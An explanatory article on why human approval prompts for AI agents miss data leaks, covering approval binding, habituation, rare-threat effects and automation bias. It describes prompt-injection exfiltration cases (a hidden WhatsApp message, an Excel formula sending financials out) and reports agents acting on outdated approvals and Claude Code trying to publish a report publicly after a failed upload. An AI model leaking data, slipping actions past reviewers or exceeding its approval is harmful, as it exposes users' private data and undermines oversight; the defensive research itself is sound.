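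An employer may want more caution. Even people who used the ledger leaned slightly towards approving, and sending raw invoices to the wrong person can do far more harm than delaying an email. The best threshold for approval depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how many harmless requests the reviewer sees for each harmful one.

### Tying the approval to the action that runs

A bound approval covers only the exact arguments shown in the prompt, including the content and the destination, and lapses if any of them change before the action runs.

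The UT Austin slides describe one way to build it. The program prepares the action without running it and calculates a digest, a short string of characters that depends on every detail of the action. The approval records this digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time (15 minutes in the slides' example) and a single-use code. Just before running the action, the program calculates the digest again and stops if the two differ. If the agent had rewritten report.csv after the user approved it, the file name would be the same, but a digest of the contents would no longer match.

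An approval can also become outdated even when the action hasn't changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an invoice payment, and then someone blocks the vendor. The old approval should no longer authorize the payment, so the program also has to recheck the facts behind the decision. For an email to a mailing list, these might include who is on the list.

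Payment law contains a similar rule. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a European regulation on electronic payments, requires the payer to know the amount and the payee. The code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. The payer can approve several payments together, but the code must then match the total and the named payees. Agents could group outbound actions in the same way and still bind each approval to the specific actions in the group.

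*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counts 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in agent products where an approval did not properly cover what ran.

Developers can't rely on the model to check that an approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro gave agents tasks in which they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then altered the approval or a condition partway through. Without notice of the alteration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the change without valid authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With timely notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. In some cases, the models' tools gave them no way to find out about the alteration. The service that carries out the action is in a better position to check.

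Strict binding can also lead to more prompts, because the reviewer may be asked again whenever an approval lapses. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, some approvals lapsed because someone had changed a part of a record that the agent had never read. A "don't ask again" rule avoids those prompts, but it no longer ties the approval to a single action.

Binding an approval to a file's exact contents also can't make up for a prompt that leaves out the important facts. If the reviewer sees only the name report.csv, they can approve the file without knowing that it contains the raw rows, and the agent will still send those rows to the auditor.

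## How stolen data passes as ordinary text

A reviewer can miss a leak even when the approval prompt shows the whole request, because each part may look like everyday work. The command or file may have a familiar name, and the data may go to a service the user trusts. Private facts may appear in a normal sentence instead of a table of records, and in a long message the reviewer may stop reading before reaching them.

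### Familiar names

A familiar name reassures the reviewer but doesn't determine what a file contains or what a command does, as with report.csv and the setup script. The command `npm run analyze` runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". That script is usually a harmless tool that examines the finished program, but the agent may have changed it since the user last looked.

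A browser game from May 2026 gives some idea of how often people overlook this. Scale X's blog post *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* presents it as a test of how well people tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. For 60 seconds, the player approves or denies commands from a simulated coding agent. A log above each prompt shows what the agent has been doing. The player loses points for mistakes, and some mistakes also freeze the game for a few seconds.

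Wauters (2026), who made the game, analysed more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Each run had about ten decisions, three or four of which concerned a threat.

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Obviously destructive** | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| **Lasting changes** | Adding a job that keeps running on a schedule | 23.8% |
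| **Exfiltration and code execution** | Contacting an unknown outside address | 33.4% |
| **Outside the agent's task** | Reading a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players recognised destructive commands fairly reliably but missed commands in the exfiltration category nearly three times as often as destructive ones. About 35 percent caught every threat they saw, though some did so by blocking everything. 20.8 percent caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands, and 7 percent approved every prompt.

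Players missed `npm run analyze` most often, approving it 64.7 percent of the time. The log above the prompt showed the script's contents, including a step that sent its output to an outside server. Two other threats also used familiar script names, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, and players approved them 48.0 and 44.9 percent of the time. Overall, players missed these three commands in 52.5 percent of 9,482 decisions, compared with 28.4 percent for the other exfiltration-style commands.

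Wauters suggests that players may not have read the log closely. That is likely, since they had an average of about six seconds per decision, far less than people took in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. But some players may have read the log and seen nothing wrong. The data that left the computer in the `analyze` case was a report on a program's structure, which many programmers would not consider secret. The 64.7 percent therefore probably includes some people who disagreed with the game as well as many who didn't read the log closely.

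### Harmless commands that look dangerous

Players also blocked commands that the game classed as safe. In 59 percent of cases, they blocked a change to an internal package registry, the company server from which a project downloads its components. In 45 percent, they blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which programmers often run to clear the output of an earlier build before building again. In 43 percent, they blocked a command that stops whatever program is using a particular network port.

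The command `rm -rf` deletes files without asking for confirmation, and it is notorious because a mistake in the rest of the line can erase a whole disk. In the game, it appeared both in the threats that players caught most reliably and in this routine cleanup. Players refused the cleanup more often (45 percent) than the `analyze` script that sent data out (35 percent).

Wauters chose these examples because players so often got them wrong, so they don't represent commands in general. But they suggest that both mistakes can come from reacting to how dangerous a command looks. A reviewer who judges this way can't solve the problem by being stricter, because refusing more dangerous-looking commands would block a lot of routine cleanup before it stopped a leak with an ordinary name.

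Some of these refusals were reasonable, however. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one player argued that an instruction to switch registries is a warning sign, because a company would normally have set the registry already. The game's author, posting as Wirbelwind (2026) in *Show HN*, agreed to move the command to the category of lasting changes. Wauters' later statistics still count the command as harmless, so the 59 percent is a poor measure of false refusals. Other players said they had refused deletions because the prompt didn't show which folder the agent was in, or had refused to stop a program because they didn't know what it was.

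Whether a command is safe to approve can also depend on the user. The game counts reading the shell's startup file as a threat because some programmers keep passwords there, but the command is harmless for those who don't. Players approved it 45.9 percent of the time. A reviewer at their own computer would at least know what the file contained.

The overall miss rates don't apply to ordinary work. The players chose to play, and many probably came from a forum for programmers, although some didn't know the JavaScript tools that the commands came from. The figures also count runs, so people who played several times count more than once. Time pressure probably made players miss more threats than they would at work. But the game warned them that threats were present, and about 34 percent of the commands were threats. Real attacks are far rarer and so harder to catch. Comparisons between commands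 are more informative than the rates, because players judged all the commands under the same conditions.

### Destinations the user trusts

Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* warns that data could leak through a Slack connector made by Anthropic, even when an administrator had restricted it to posting in a single private channel. Users and developers might reasonably have concluded that such posts needed no supervision. Many people judge an outbound action mainly by where it goes, and when an agent asks to post a project summary in the team's own channel, the data seems to stay inside the company.

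Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar weakness (Willison, 2026). The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because sending messages to the user seemed safe. But when the user opened such a message, its images could leak private data in the same way as images in an assistant's answer. An approval prompt might not have helped, since the reviewer would have seen their own address as the recipient.

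A trusted service can also contain both private and public spaces. Programmers often upload, or "push", code to a hosting site. Anthropic points out that the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the code goes to the team's private repository or a public one. A reviewer who sees only the site's name can't tell which.

In one case inside Anthropic, with no attacker involved, Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A person reviewing the request could have seen it as a sensible way around the failed upload, because the user did want the report shared and programmers often use such sites.

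### Private facts in a normal reply

A leak can look like ordinary correspondence. Suppose an agent drafts a reply to a client who wants to move a meeting: "Thursday is difficult because Priya is in hospital, but Friday works." The reply is polite and accurate, and it answers the question, but it also tells the client about a colleague's health. A reviewer who checks only whether the reply is correct will probably approve it.

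Agents also leak private data without being attacked. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests for three versions of this mistake in agents that work across a person's email, calendar and to-do lists: including private items that happened to be on the screen next to the ones needed, answering a vague request with far more personal detail than it called for, and sending suitable content to an unsuitable person. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) warns that an agent can complete its task and still share unnecessary data with people who were not meant to have it. Completing the task is therefore not evidence that the message is safe to send.

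Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested whether people notice such disclosures. They gave each of 300 people in the United States one of six writing tasks, such as replying to a mother who asks about work or posting about an upcoming trip. Participants wrote their own version first, then read an agent's version, which always disclosed sensitive information, such as confidential details of the person's work. They could prefer either version or say that both were good. The survey didn't mention privacy until they had chosen.

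Almost half of the participants (48.0 percent) preferred the agent's version or liked both. Participants later rated how harmful it would be to disclose each sensitive item. On average, their own drafts had disclosed 15.7 percent of the items they rated as harmful to disclose. That figure would have risen to 38.4 percent if they had sent the version they preferred, or to 55.0 percent if everyone who liked both had sent the agent's.

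Only 28.3 percent chose their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others cited the text's tone, wording or usefulness. Some people therefore avoided the leak only because they disliked the agent's style, and they might have accepted a more fluent draft. Yet 63.7 percent of the participants had said they would rather review an agent's response than let it go out automatically.

Participants in the experiment chose between two drafts instead of approving or refusing an action, as they would at an approval prompt. They also wrote their own version first, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, may have made them more attentive than a busy user. On the other hand, the survey explained who might be affected before it asked for the harm ratings, so some people may have rated a disclosure as harmful only because of that explanation. Still, the text was short and fully visible, and the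 disclosures were in plain English, so participants could spot them without technical knowledge or access to hidden history.

The wording can also be innocent. *AgentTell* (2026) reports tests of web-browsing agents that knew a secret about the user and had been explicitly told to protect the user's privacy. In 61.1 percent of 7,630 sessions, the agent selected the website option that matched the secret. A general option would also have completed the task without revealing anything, but the agent chose it in only 31.2 percent of sessions. Agents without a secret chose the general option 87.2 percent of the time.

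In a hypothetical case, an agent that knows a user has diabetes might pick the diabetic edition of a recipe newsletter when the general edition would have done. The website's owner could infer the illness from the choice. A reviewer asked to approve the choice would see no private information in it, and might be pleased that it suited the user.

### Long messages

Reviewers are also likely to miss private information in a long message. For example, a two-page project update for a client might include one sentence near the end that mentions the price another client pays. If the update is accurate and well organized, the reviewer may read the first page carefully, find nothing wrong, and skim the rest.

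People are used to accepting long documents without reading them. In a comparison group of 39 people in *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), 97.4 percent consented to privacy policies containing harmful terms. That figure overstates the problem for approval prompts, since almost everyone has learned to click through privacy policies and few people treat their own outgoing email that way. But a reviewer who approves dozens of long messages from an agent could easily form the same habit.

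Telling reviewers to look again may not help much if checking takes a lot of work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave participants a simulated email task in which the agent's replies leaked private information. They found that 9.3 percent of participants noticed anything wrong, and that an interrupting alert raised this only to 15 percent. The researchers attribute the small increase to the effort of checking.

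### Two approval prompts that looked harmless

In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025), the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a data leak using an agent that could read and send a user's WhatsApp messages. Text from an attacker had misled the agent. When the agent was about to send a message, the user saw a confirmation dialog that technically contained the stolen data but appeared to show only a phone number and a message saying "Hi".

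The phone number was not the intended recipient's. People who rely on their contact list rarely know numbers by heart, so many users would not have noticed. The message also continued beyond the visible part of the field, and the hidden part contained the user's private chats. If the user approved what looked like a greeting, the chat history went to the attacker.

This dialog included the exact arguments of the tool call, but part of the message was out of view, and the recipient appeared as a number that few people could check. Showing the contact's name, or warning that the number was not in the contact list, would have made the wrong recipient easier to spot. Showing the message's full length would have given the reviewer a reason to look further.

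Invariant Labs did not test how many people would approve the approval dialog's request, and it reported no real victims. An attentive user could have found the private chats by reading through the whole field. The demonstration shows that a dialog can contain the evidence of a leak and still look harmless at first glance.

A second case involved Claude for Excel, Anthropic's spreadsheet assistant, then in limited testing. PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes a November 2025 demonstration in which a user copied industry statistics from an outside source into a confidential financial model. The statistics contained planted instructions. The user asked Claude to compare the two sets of figures and produce a visualization.

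The approval prompt, labelled "Add visualization", asked the user to let Claude set a cell range. This matched the user's request, and a change to a cell doesn't look like an outbound action. But the new cell contained a formula that made Excel send a summary of the company's revenue growth and margins to the attacker's server. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* explains that the prompt didn't show the formula. Even a reviewer who understood such formulas therefore had nothing to examine.

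In some runs, the result looked normal too. Claude checked the cell before the image had loaded, concluded that something had gone wrong and replaced the image with an ordinary chart, but the data had already left by then. The user had asked for and approved a visualization, and the spreadsheet now contained one, with no sign that anything else had happened.

Anthropic later added a red warning for formulas that can contact outside servers, with the full formula displayed. When PromptArmor tested the new version, the warning did not always appear and could omit part of the address in the formula. It is still a clear improvement, because it alerts the user that a change to a spreadsheet may also send data out. The user then has to decide whether an unfamiliar web address belongs in a chart they asked for.

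## What repetition and rarity do to attention

A reviewer may have every fact needed to recognise a leak and still approve it because they no longer read the prompts closely. Repetition is one cause, since people respond less to something the more often they see it. Psychologists call this habituation, and approval fatigue is largely habituation to approval prompts, combined with some tiredness and hurry. Rarity is another cause, since people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

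Most approval gates produce both repetition and rarity, because a reviewer who sees many prompts sees mostly harmless ones. The two are still separate problems. A reviewer who answers three prompts per working day probably won't tire of them, but if one request in 10,000 is a leak, the first will take about 13 years to appear on average.

### One dangerous command per session

The most direct evidence on agents comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did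 no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent (95 percent interval, about 12 to 16 percent). Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and its rate stayed flat no matter how long the session had lasted.

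Anthropic also compared its classifier with the testers command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Testers caught about 5 percent of what the classifier missed, compared with about 15 percent of what it blocked, so they did not make up for its failures.

In the earlier hypothetical example, where 80 of 100 leaks raise a prompt, reviewers would stop about 11 leaks at a catch rate of 13.6 percent and 4 at a rate of 5 percent.

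### How far to trust the 13.6 percent

The testers had little at stake. The code wasn't theirs, and they might reasonably have thought that even a destructive command would hurt nobody in a throwaway environment. In a laboratory study of browser warnings reviewed in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning. Some felt safe there, and others wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53 percent of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did. A programmer with real credentials on the computer would probably catch more than the testers did, though nobody knows how much more.

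Other features of the experiment should have made the task easier. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people careful, and the command was clearly dangerous. A request like the one to send report.csv to the auditor gives a reviewer much less to notice.

The commands were not all attempts at exfiltration, and Anthropic gives no breakdown by type. The mix could matter a good deal, as it did in the browser game. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the 13.6 percent isn't enough to judge how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones.

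The fall from 17 to 5 percent is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point, or how many testers had already answered 50 prompts. People who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest, so part of the fall may reflect differences between testers. Even if none of it does, either repetition or rarity could explain the fall, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts is more used to them and also has better reason to expect nothing dangerous.

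Even near the start of the session, testers caught only 17 percent of dangerous commands. Repetition within the session can't be the main reason for those early misses, although some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work.

Anthropic sells the automated alternative and had built the classifier to block commands of broadly this kind, so the true gap is probably smaller than 89 against 13.6, though only a very large bias could account for all of it. But the comparison is with people who click through prompts in an unfamiliar project. For someone who approves every action carefully, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the switch to automated review "arguably a regression".

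### What an approval rate can show

That earlier article reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of approval prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97 percent. Anthropic sees such a high rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

If most prompts are for safe commands, the rate says very little about attention. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is a leak, and compare four imaginary reviewers:

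| Reviewer | Leaks refused | Harmless requests refused | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Makes no mistakes** | 100% | 0% | 99.99% |
| **Catches every leak but is sometimes overcautious** | 100% | 3% | 96.99% |
| **Refuses 3 percent at random without reading** | 3% | 3% | 97.00% |
| **Approves everything** | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect reviewer approves more than real users do. The second and third reviewers have almost the same approval rate, although one stops every leak and the other lets through 97 in 100.

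An approval rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate, because reviewers can't refuse more harmful requests than they refuse requests of all kinds:

catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) ÷ share of requests that are harmful

If a tenth of all requests were harmful, a 97 percent approval rate would mean that reviewers caught at most 30 percent of the harmful ones. If only one in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers with the same approval rate could have caught all of them or none.

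The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have improved and proposed fewer actions they disliked, or the people who refused most may have moved to another permission mode.

Anthropic also compares commands with plans. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of commands, so they don't approve everything and will push back when shown something they want to read. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. They may reject one because it misses a step or because they prefer another approach, and neither reason concerns security. Once they have accepted a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be fine. The rejection rate for plans therefore doesn't show that 3 percent is too low for commands.

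### Browser warnings that people heeded

The largest study of browser warnings contradicts the old view that people ignore every security message. In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded how users of Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing.

Most people turned back at five of the six types of browser warning. Users clicked through between 9 and 23 percent of warnings that a site was spreading malicious software or impersonating another site. For warnings about SSL, the system that encrypts a connection and checks a website's identity, they clicked through 33.0 percent in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome.

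The warnings that people heeded were nearly always right. Both browsers took their lists of malicious sites from the same Google service, whose false alarm rate Akhawe and Felt describe as negligible. But an SSL warning often means only that someone has set up a server badly, and users may have learned the difference. Some users also knew what they were doing when they clicked through. A fifth of the Firefox users who went past an SSL warning unticked a box that was on by default, which takes some thought.

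Design and repetition probably account for part of the difference between the browsers. Getting past Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and the browser then remembered the exception, so the warning didn't normally reappear for the same site. Chrome's warning took one click to get past and reappeared at every visit. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. They also found signs that technically skilled users ignored warnings more often, which may apply to programmers who review agents' actions.

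A browser shows a malware warning because it has detected a problem with a particular site. An ordinary approval prompt appears because the action belongs to a class, such as sending email or running a shell command, in which nearly every action is harmless. In this respect, approval prompts are more like the SSL warnings that Chrome users clicked past. The browser study is good evidence that people will stop for a rare and reliable alarm, but it gives no reason to expect the same care for a prompt that appears 50 times a day and is almost never about a real threat.

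### Habituation in the scanner and on the phone

In a brain-imaging study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply when people saw the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity also fell for repeated pictures of ordinary software, but less steeply. The researchers concluded that habituation results naturally from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

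Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied how attention to repeated warnings changed over a working week. Fifteen people each lay in a scanner at the same time of day for five days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings changed appearance with each showing. The average number of places where a person's eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

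Looking less isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who knows a message's layout can read it in fewer glances, and the people in the scanner made no decisions that could have been wrong. But looking less is dangerous at an approval gate because the layout stays the same while the one detail that matters changes. For example, an agent's email card has the same layout whether the recipient is a colleague or a stranger.

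The same researchers then ran a field experiment in which people did have to decide. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones from an app store the researchers had secretly built. A warning listed the permissions each app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as one to delete their photos, and they knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many risky apps. They saw fewer than five warnings per weekday.

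Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at the start and 55 percent after three weeks. A second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, ended at 76 percent. In a statistical model of the results, each additional warning lowered the first group's odds of a correct refusal by about 2.7 percent, which compounds to a drop of roughly three quarters over 50 warnings. The odds seemed to be about twice as high for a warning that came after a break of a day or more, though that estimate is imprecise.

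Rarity can't explain the decline, because about a third of the warnings were risky throughout. Confusion about what to refuse can't explain it either, since the students had learned the list. But nothing bad happened when students accepted a forbidden permission, because the researchers had checked that the apps were safe. Some students may have kept reading the warnings but stopped believing them. Users of agents are in much the same position, because they see no bad result when they approve a harmless command and often see none when they approve a leak.

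Habituation can also come from outside the approval gate. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which people's reduced response to frequent everyday notifications carried over to security warnings. It argues that this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. A person may therefore respond less to pop-ups even before the agent makes its first request.

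### What practitioners say about their own habits

Interviews and a survey by Salerno and colleagues suggest that some programmers know they are paying less attention to permission requests. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on these requests, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default. The true shares are probably higher, because people tend to underreport their bad habits.

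Only 47.7 percent believed they read requests carefully, but 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions. Someone who glances at every prompt and studies a few could answer the two questions differently. About a third said they skimmed, 31.8 percent looked at the file name, and 25.2 percent looked at the command or title.

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and "stopped caring." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third still read and answered each request but found it exhausting. One person also described approving requests without much thought when rushing to meet a deadline.

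It is sensible for reviewers who face too many prompts to check some more carefully than others, and people in the survey described reasonable ways of choosing. 76.6 percent said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6 percent did so when a request was unexpected. Reviewers with these habits should catch a surprising deletion, but they are less likely to catch the invoice leak, because nothing about that request is unexpected.

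Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A system that learns from a user's past decisions could learn to approve an action the user has never properly considered. Fatigue would then lower both factors in the formula for leaks stopped, because reviewers would catch fewer of the leaks they saw and the system would show them fewer.

### Searching for something that is almost never there

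Research on rarity began with visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects, a simplified version of airport luggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of them. They missed 16 percent when one picture in ten contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

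Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these misses were slips of the hand. After a long run of empty pictures, people press the "no" key before they have finished looking, and often realise it at once. When volunteers could correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also let people correct themselves, but used pictures that looked more like luggage X-rays, and rarity still led to more misses. The dispute is less important for an approval gate, because a slip and an oversight both send the data, and noticing the mistake a second later usually doesn't bring it back.

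Experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that rarity mainly raises the threshold for saying "yes". People need stronger evidence, but they remain about as able to tell pictures that contain a target from pictures that don't. In the terms used earlier for the ledger experiment, the criterion c rises while the sensitivity d′ stays roughly the same. This is compatible with an earlier study of medical images that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur and colleagues, 2003) varied the share of chest images that showed an abnormality between 2 and 28 percent, but it measured how well readers could separate normal from abnormal images, whatever threshold each reader applied.

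Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, tested the effect of rarity in simulated office work rather than with pictures. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1 percent. Of these experiments, this is the closest to approving an agent's outbound actions, because participants judged messages while doing other work.

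A rough calculation shows how much the threshold could matter for approval prompts. Suppose that Anthropic's testers refused 3 percent of harmless commands, as Claude Code's users do. Their catch rate of 13.6 percent would then imply a sensitivity (d′) of 0.78 and a threshold (c) of 1.49. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the conventional prompt had values of 1.26 and 0.75. If they had kept their sensitivity but adopted the testers' threshold, their catch rate would have fallen from 45 to about 19 percent. On these assumptions, most of the gap between the two experiments comes from how readily people refused, and less from how well they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But the 3 percent is a guess, and the tasks were quite different.

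Nobody has tested people at rates anywhere near one in 10,000, because observing 100 decisions about leaks would take a million prompts. Even the lowest rate in these experiments, 1 percent, would be a very high rate of attack for an ordinary office.

### A base-rate example

Rarity also affects how much a refusal means, even if the reviewer's attention never drops. Assume again that one request in 10,000 is a leak. Let reviewers perform as well as people did with the conventional prompt in the ledger experiment, with a catch rate of 45 percent and a false refusal rate of 8.3 percent (10 of 120). Out of a million requests:

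| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaks** | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| **Harmless requests** | 83,325 | 916,575 | 999,900 |

The reviewers refuse 83,370 requests, and 45 of those refusals stop a leak. That is about one in 1,850. In the notation of probability, with p for the share of requests that are leaks:

P(leak | refusal) = (p × catch rate) ÷ [p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false refusal rate] ≈ 0.00054

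A person who answers 50 prompts a day would see about one leak in 200 working days, and would be slightly more likely to approve it than refuse it. In that time they would also refuse more than 800 harmless requests, or about four a day. Because they would rarely find out which refusal had been right, they would mainly learn that refusing causes delay.

The rate of one leak in 10,000 requests is an assumption, because nobody has published the real rate. The share of refusals that are correct changes almost in proportion to the leak rate. At one leak in 1,000 requests, about one refusal in 186 would be correct.

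A better prompt hardly changes this ratio. With the rates for the ledger, reviewers would stop 76 of the 100 leaks instead of 45, a worthwhile gain, but they would also refuse more harmless requests, so only about one refusal in 1,870 would be correct. If reviewers caught 45 percent of leaks, they could refuse only about one harmless request in 2,500 for one refusal in ten to be correct.

So a reviewer who raises their threshold when leaks are rare may be behaving quite sensibly. The standard rule in signal detection theory makes this precise. Let L be how many times likelier the evidence on the prompt would be if the request were a leak than if it were harmless. Refusing is the better choice when:

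L > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a missed leak)

If one request in 10,000 is a leak, and a leak does 1,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, then refusing is justified only when the evidence is about ten times as likely with a leak as without one (an L of about 10). An unknown recipient might easily meet that standard. A prompt that shows only an ordinary file name and the expected auditor has an L of about 1, so a perfectly attentive reviewer who had forgotten the restriction would be right to approve it on that evidence. To justify refusing such requests, a leak would have to do about 10,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, which is conceivable for a hospital's patient records but not for most office files.

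### Catch rates in the agent studies

Two other experiments offer a comparison for the 13.6 percent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. No attacker was involved, but seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions.

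Li and colleagues, whose email task came up earlier, gave each of 303 people three tasks from a set of nine, and every task contained an attack. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual. The experiment therefore measured whether people noticed something, which may not lead them to refuse the action.

| Study | How often a threat appeared | What people knew | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
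| **Wauters (browser game)** | About one command in three | The game warned them of threats | 66.3% |
| **Yan** | 7 of 18 actions | They were supervising an agent and had answered questions about permissions | 59.6% |
| **Hossain and colleagues (conventional prompt)** | Every second request | Their task was to approve or deny requests | 45.0% |
| **Anthropic** | One command per session | Someone was evaluating them, but not on what | 13.6% |
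| **Li and colleagues** | Every task | They had a job to finish with an agent's help | 8.6% to 25.0% noticed |

The first four rows fit the low-prevalence effect fairly well, since people caught far more where threats were common. The last row doesn't fit, because participants met an attack in every task, yet only 8.6 percent noticed anything wrong when given just a general disclaimer at the start. Frequent attacks probably can't make people expect them if they don't notice the first few.

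How people understood their task seems to matter more. In the three studies with the highest catch rates, the task was to judge the agent's actions. The testers and the participants in the study by Li and colleagues were trying to get something else done. That study randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of warning, so it allows a fairer comparison than the rows of the table do. The share of people who noticed anything was 8.6 percent with the disclaimer, 20.0 percent with a constant reminder, and 25.0 percent with an alert that interrupted the work. However, the alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so it gave people a clue about that particular output as well as a general reason for caution.

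The type of action can matter as much as any of this. Yan's participants saw all seven cases of overreach under the same conditions. They blocked 79 percent of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, 65 percent of attempts to read the user's private messages, and 12 percent of attempts to phone the airport and confirm the flight. Many probably thought the call was a good idea. A different set of seven actions could have made the average blocking rate much higher or lower.

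When people work with an agent, threats are rare and unannounced, and approval prompts interrupt another task. Only Anthropic's experiment combined all three conditions, so its result is a better guide to everyday approval than the rates of 45 percent and above. Threats in ordinary work are much rarer than one per session, which would lower the catch rate further, but reviewers also know and care about their own files, which would raise it. No study in the table measured the net effect.

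## Trust in the agent and absorption in the task

A reviewer who sees few prompts and isn't tired may still approve a leak because they trust the agent or want to finish the task. Psychologists studied trust in automated systems long before language models existed. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to accept what such a system proposes without enough checking. Complacency is a related tendency to stop watching a system closely because it usually works.

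### Automation bias in a flight simulator

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on both problems in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method. Eighty students each used a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of the students, a computer aid announced these events and told them what to do.

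The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed events that the aid didn't announce** | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| **Wrong instructions followed** | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | None given |
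| **Correct responses overall** | 88.7 of 100 | 83.7 of 100 |

Only one student ignored all six wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six. Researchers call it a commission error when a person follows wrong instructions from automation, either without checking other evidence or despite evidence against them. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the automation didn't report it. A reviewer who approves a leak because the agent proposed it makes a commission error.

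Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these results. The students who had it all remembered that the gauges were accurate, and on average they thought the aid was about 82 percent reliable, when the true figure was 94 percent. Relying on it even helped them respond correctly more often than the students without it. But they did badly on the few events where the aid was wrong, which are the kind of events an approval gate is meant to catch.

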